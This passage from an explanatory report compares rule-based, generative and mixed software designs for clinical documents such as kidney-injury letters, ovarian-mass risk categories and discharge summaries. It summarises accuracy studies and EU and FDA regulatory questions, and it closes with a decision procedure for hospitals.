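An earlier BabyTalk prototype had been no better than charts at helping doctors and nurses make decisions. Lecture slides from the University of Malta report an experiment in which they chose what to do for a baby after seeing charts, computer-generated text or human-written text. Their average scores were 0.34 with charts, 0.33 with the generated text and 0.39 with the human text. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that telling a coherent story, with causes and a clear overall picture, remained a major challenge for such software.

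### Where rules fail

Rule-based systems can still make many errors after long use, as computer readings of electrocardiograms show. Traditional programs measure the trace and apply written criteria to the measurements. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compares such readings with a careful analysis of 526 patients' recordings and finds that about 39 percent of the readings were wrong. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* reports that physicians changed about 30 percent of the automatic readings in a set of 159,630 recordings, though some of those changes may have affected only the wording. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7 percent, compared with 41.5 percent among those with 16 to 23 years, so some junior doctors may be leaving errors uncorrected.

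The Swedish study *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 primary-care patients whose electrocardiogram software had diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was false for 89 patients, and their doctors failed to correct it in 36 cases. As a result, twelve patients took blood-thinning drugs they did not need. An auditor could presumably have found which criterion produced each false diagnosis, but that would not have protected the patients.

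The kidney algorithm has a similar weakness. *Maximising Acute Kidney Injury Alerts* compares its output with the judgement of an experienced kidney specialist. The algorithm detected 90.5 percent of the patients with a confirmed acute injury, but it also flagged 14 percent of the patients who had only long-standing kidney disease. In those cases the algorithm could calculate correctly and still give the wrong diagnosis, because a change in creatinine is only an indirect sign of what is happening in the kidney. The rule also cannot produce an alert for a patient who has no earlier result. In Johnson and colleagues' database of 642,337 adults, only 27 percent had the two results that the rule needs.

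Rule sets also become hard to maintain as they grow. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose clinicians wrote 231 rules for 184 symptoms, just to decide which patients' messages are emergencies. Those symptoms can form 16,836 pairs, too many to write a rule for each, so the clinicians wrote rules for the combinations they expected to matter and have had to add more as new cases arrived. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that early medical expert systems were hard to expand and adapt because people had to enter so much of the knowledge by hand.

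Speech is the most serious obstacle for a rule-based scribe. BT-Nurse used keywords and simple parsing to extract a little information from typed notes, and could recognise "bolus of sodium chloride infusing" as a drug and a method. But a consultant who wants another creatinine test might say "let's do those bloods again next Thursday", which contains neither "repeat" nor "creatinine". A keyword rule would miss that request, but it might pick up "no need to repeat the creatinine" and put an unnecessary test in the letter.

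Missing information limits generative systems as much as rule-based ones, because better language processing cannot supply what the software never receives. The 2022 study *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?* found that most of the content of discharge summaries came from outside the inpatient record. Much of it was in older records and referral letters, and some came from the physicians' memory and reasoning.

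### A model reads and rules decide

In one mixed design, a language model turns free text into a fixed set of fields, and rules use those fields to reach a conclusion. In *Improving O-RADS Risk Stratification from Ultrasound Reports*, Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this design on Chinese ultrasound reports of 390 ovarian masses, using O-RADS, a standard scale for the risk that such a mass is cancerous. A model extracted 17 features, such as solid parts or fluid in the abdomen, and a short program applied the official O-RADS rules to them. The researchers compared this with asking a model for the O-RADS category directly, with or without the rules in its instructions.

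| Method | Accuracy across eight models |
|---|---|
| Model decides from its general knowledge | 65.6–92.8% |
| Model decides with the rules in its instructions | 82.6–95.9% |
| Model extracts features, program applies the rules | 95.6–99.2% |
| Original reports by clinicians | 87.7% |

Experts determined the correct answers by reading the same reports, not by examining tissue, and the researchers excluded reports that lacked key features. The table therefore shows how well each method applies O-RADS to a complete description, which is easier than assessing a patient.

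The best mixed system, which used Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, put only three masses in the wrong category. All three errors arose when the model read the text, and the rules then correctly processed the wrong features. The model invented a feature in one case and missed a feature in the other two. One of these omissions moved a mass from the highest risk category to a much lower one.

Software can also assign the correct category after extracting some features incorrectly. Gemini extracted 98.9 percent of the features correctly, which leaves roughly 70 errors across the 390 masses. Almost none of these errors changed the category, but they would enter the record if the software printed the extracted features in the report. A hospital should therefore test the extracted features as well as the final category.

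The Indian system that Jagga and colleagues describe has used the same design with patients since June 2026. It serves nurses at Noora Health, a non-profit that answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp, many from pregnant women and new mothers. The system identifies urgent messages rather than writing clinical reports, but it also has to interpret informal language. A model matches phrases such as "bachcha move nahi kar raha" (the baby is not moving) to a list of symptoms, and rules determine whether the message is an emergency.

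The researchers compared the mixed system with two alternatives on 427 past messages, 147 of them emergencies. Their original system, a model with a list of danger signs, found 56.5 percent of the emergencies. The same model found 83.7 percent when its instructions included the clinicians' rules, and the mixed system found 81.0 percent. The rules greatly improved detection, but it made no measurable difference whether the model or a separate program applied them. The separate program costs more to run, but it makes errors traceable.

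One woman asked what to do about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs. The model wrongly recorded that the mother had difficulty breathing, so a rule raised an alarm. Engineers would have to correct this extraction error. Another woman wrote that her nine months were complete and the date of her operation had passed. The system missed this emergency because its vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy, but clinicians could add the entry themselves. On the test messages, the system still missed 28 emergencies.

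Noora's clinicians have added 48 rules since launch without changing the model's instructions. Jagga and colleagues say that such additions do not break what already worked. That seems too optimistic, because one of the false alarms they report came from a rule that treated any prolonged bleeding after birth as an emergency. Testing each new rule on the symptoms already extracted from past messages would catch many such problems without rerunning the model.

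A mixed system can also withhold a decision when evidence is missing. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes software that checks whether a patient's documentation supports a bill. A model assesses the documentation and must quote it word for word, and rules then determine the outcome. If the quotation or the relevant billing rule is missing, the software does not confirm that the bill is supported. The researchers acknowledge that an assessment can pass all these checks and still be wrong. They tested the design with only 28 billing rules, on short cases that a language model had drafted.

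### Rules fix the facts and a model writes

The opposite arrangement, in which rules decide what the report will state and a language model writes the prose, suits reports whose facts are already in structured data. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict version on statistical research reports. The software first builds a list of permitted claims, each with its source, its numbers, the direction of the effect and a limit on how strongly the report may word it. A program prints the numbers, and the model writes only the connecting text.

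In one study, researchers repeatedly generated reports on brain scans from the same data. The numbers in the reports overlapped by 98.5 percent, but by only 61.1 percent when a model chose which findings to put into a template, and by at most 32.3 percent without a template. Reports with the same layout can contain different facts, so a buyer should ask who or what selects the content of a template.

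The strict version also never reversed the result of a clinical trial, whereas the template version did so in 17 of the 119 reports that stated a clear direction. Part of that advantage comes from the design, because the software stored the correct direction before the model wrote anything. If the stored direction were wrong, every report would repeat the error and be what Fan and colleagues call "reproducibly incorrect".

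The kidney letter shows another way this design can fail. Suppose the rules supply "acute kidney injury, stage 1" and "ibuprofen stopped", and the model joins them as "acute kidney injury, stage 1, caused by ibuprofen". The model has kept both facts but added a cause that nobody stated. A check that compared only numbers and drug names would miss this error. Fan and colleagues try to prevent it by telling the model which kinds of wording it may use for each claim.

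Automatic checks of the finished text can pass a wrong report or fail a correct one. In one study, a checker gave full marks to a report that stated the opposite of the trial's result, because the report used the right numbers. It gave zero to a correct report that described an increase as a change from 2.77 to 5.76 without using the word "increase". *Medi-Gemma* (2026) describes a clinical system that uses rules both before and after the model writes. Rule-based software first calculates the patient's measurements, and safety rules then check the model's answer, though they can catch only dangers that someone anticipated.

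*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) applies a looser mixed design to neonatal care, the setting BabyTalk was built for. At a hospital in India, a language model drafts each section of a newborn's discharge summary. Rules then insert the identifiers, dates, body measurements and ranges of vital signs, and the model polishes the prose. In 401 admissions, these summaries scored 0.91 out of 1 for completeness, compared with 0.67 for clinicians' own.

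That comparison is weak evidence because the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the summaries and scored them. Clinicians designed the scoring scheme but did not score the summaries. For many sections, the software also kept only the last 8,000 characters of the source text, so the summary for a baby who stayed for months could omit early events. If a section was still empty after a further search, the software wrote "Not documented during admission", which could be false if the only mention was in the text it had cut.

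### A model proposes the rules

Language models can also reduce the work of writing rules. Xu and colleagues describe a method in which a model uses statistics from patient data to suggest medically sensible thresholds and write a first set of rules as a short computer program. The model then makes small changes in response to the program's errors, and the software keeps every valid version. The finished program makes predictions without the language model, and a clinician can read it, change a threshold and run it again.

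Xu and colleagues report that these programs predicted about as well as leading machine-learning methods on several medical datasets, and did particularly well with few patients or a rare outcome. The programs predict outcomes and do not write reports, but a hospital could use similar rules to decide which findings a report should mention.

A clinician can read a rule without knowing whether it is right. A busy committee might approve a threshold of 1.4 for kidney injury, for example, because it looks almost as reasonable as 1.5. *A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery* (2026) describes several models that drew on 68 public datasets to propose rules for monitoring patients' vital signs. The paper warns that support from the literature and agreement between models are not evidence that a rule detects disease or avoids false alarms. The researchers also withheld the rules,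 so outsiders cannot audit them.

*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automatic check on the evidence that clinical rules use. The developer labels each piece of data with its purpose, field of knowledge, biological scale and method of collection. A second set of rules, called meta-predicates, states which kinds of evidence each clinical rule may use. If an edit makes a clinical rule use the wrong kind, the software rejects the rule before processing any patient's data.

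The researchers demonstrated this on a public dataset of 5.6 million genetic variants, from which the rules selected 55 as possibly harmful. For one variant, a log lists 14 tests in order. The first 13 did not apply, and the rules selected the variant because of the last. For the kidney rule, a constraint could require the baseline to come from a laboratory result. The software would then reject a new rule that took the baseline from a number in an old letter. But it would accept a threshold of 1.4, because the constraint covers the kind of evidence, not whether the threshold is medically correct. Bouzinier and colleagues have not tested the method in live clinical care.

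### What the law makes of the choice

According to Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance*, the FDA assesses rules engines, statistical models and generative AI in the same way, by the software's purpose and whether a clinician can review the basis of its output. Rules make that basis easy to show, but the manufacturer still has to display it. A rule-based product that displays "stage 1" without the creatinine values could therefore fail the test for decision support, even though its code is clear.

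The technique matters more under the EU's AI Act, which covers only systems that infer how to generate their outputs. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this exclusion narrowly, applying it to software that follows fixed instructions without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, such as a database filter. They count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though people wrote the rules, because those systems use encoded knowledge to reason about a patient and reach a conclusion.

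The kidney calculation probably falls outside the definition, but BT-Nurse is harder to classify because it chained rules together to infer causes. The guidelines do not define a clear boundary between the two kinds of system, and elsewhere they mention "non-AI medical device expert systems". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticises the Commission for magnifying contradictions already in the recital. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* objects to some of the other exclusions, including one based partly on how long a technique has been in use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

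The exclusion is unlikely to cover mixed systems. If a language model extracts the fields or writes the prose, the product contains a component that infers, even if the rest runs on rules. The case is less clear when a model proposed the rules. Even if a doctor approved every line, people did not define the rules "solely" by themselves, and the guidelines consider how developers built a system as well as how it runs. A manufacturer that used Xu and colleagues' method should probably assume that the Act covers the result.

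Medical device law applies whichever technique a manufacturer chooses, so staying outside the AI Act by using rules avoids only the Act's additional duties, most of which are not yet in force for medical devices. Avoiding those duties is a poor reason to use rules for a task where they work badly.

### Why hospitals want auditable systems, and what they buy

Hospitals have practical reasons to prefer software they can audit. It is easier to validate when testers can try each threshold. After an incident, staff can find the faulty step and correct it without waiting for the supplier. If the hospital faces a claim, it can show a court how the software reached its output. Updates are also easier to control, because changing one rule leaves the others unchanged, while a new language model can alter every sentence.

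Noora Health, which runs such a system, explains these reasons in unusual detail. Its original model explained each decision in writing, but staff could not read tens of thousands of explanations a month. Each change to the instructions meant repeating a full evaluation and coordinating several teams. Noora chose not to train a model on its own cases because clinicians could not read or edit the policy inside it. The auditable version costs about 50 percent more per message than a model that applies the same rules itself, and Noora says this cost will be an obstacle as it grows.

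In practice, however, Ontario gave accuracy little weight when it approved its AI scribes, and many American hospitals delete the transcripts that an auditor would need. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) reports that several hospitals in Taiwan introduced a generative tool for nurses' handover notes.

Hospitals that buy generative scribes may still want auditable systems. No rule-based product can turn an ordinary consultation into a note, so a hospital that wants a scribe has to buy a generative one. Clinicians also notice faster drafting on the first day, while an audit trail may prove useful only after a serious error. A fairer test would be whether hospitals pay more for a scribe with source links, fixed versions and full logs than for one without them. Good evidence on that is lacking, so claims that the market favours auditable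 systems deserve some scepticism.

### A decision procedure

A hospital does not have to choose one technique for a whole report. It can divide the report into parts and ask the following about each:

1. **Are the source data already structured?** If they are measurements, codes or medication entries, start with rules. If they are speech or free text, a language model has to read them first.
2. **Could an error change the patient's treatment?** If so, let rules or a clinician make the decision, and display the values behind it. If a model has to extract those values, show them to the clinician next to the original words.
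3. **How much does the wording need to vary?** Use a template if a few phrases will do. If the text has to tell a story, let a model write it around facts that rules have fixed.
4. **Who will maintain the rules?** If no clinician has time to review them, a large rule set will become outdated, and the hospital should restrict rules to a few stable calculations.

The table applies the procedure to common parts of a report. The stakes are typical, and a hospital may judge them differently.

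| Part of the report | Source data | Stakes | Wording | Suggested design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of kidney injury | Laboratory results | High | Fixed | Rules and a template |
| Drugs started or stopped | Medication entries | High | Fixed | Rules and a template |
| Risk category for a mass | Dictated findings | High | Fixed | Model extracts, rules decide, clinician checks the fields |
| Course of a hospital stay | Results and notes | Mixed | Varied | Rules fix the key facts, model writes |
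| Patient's account of symptoms | Speech | Mixed | Varied | Generative model with links to the transcript |
| Follow-up tests | Speech and orders | High | Fixed | Model extracts, rules always display the field, clinician confirms |

For the kidney letter, this produces a mixed system. Rules calculate the stage and report that staff stopped ibuprofen. A model searches the ward-round transcript for follow-up requests, and a rule puts them on a separate line in the letter. The resident would see either "Follow-up tests: repeat creatinine by 19 March" or, if the model had missed the request, "Follow-up tests: none found". The second version would still be wrong, but a resident who knew that kidney injury normally calls for another blood test might ask the consultant.
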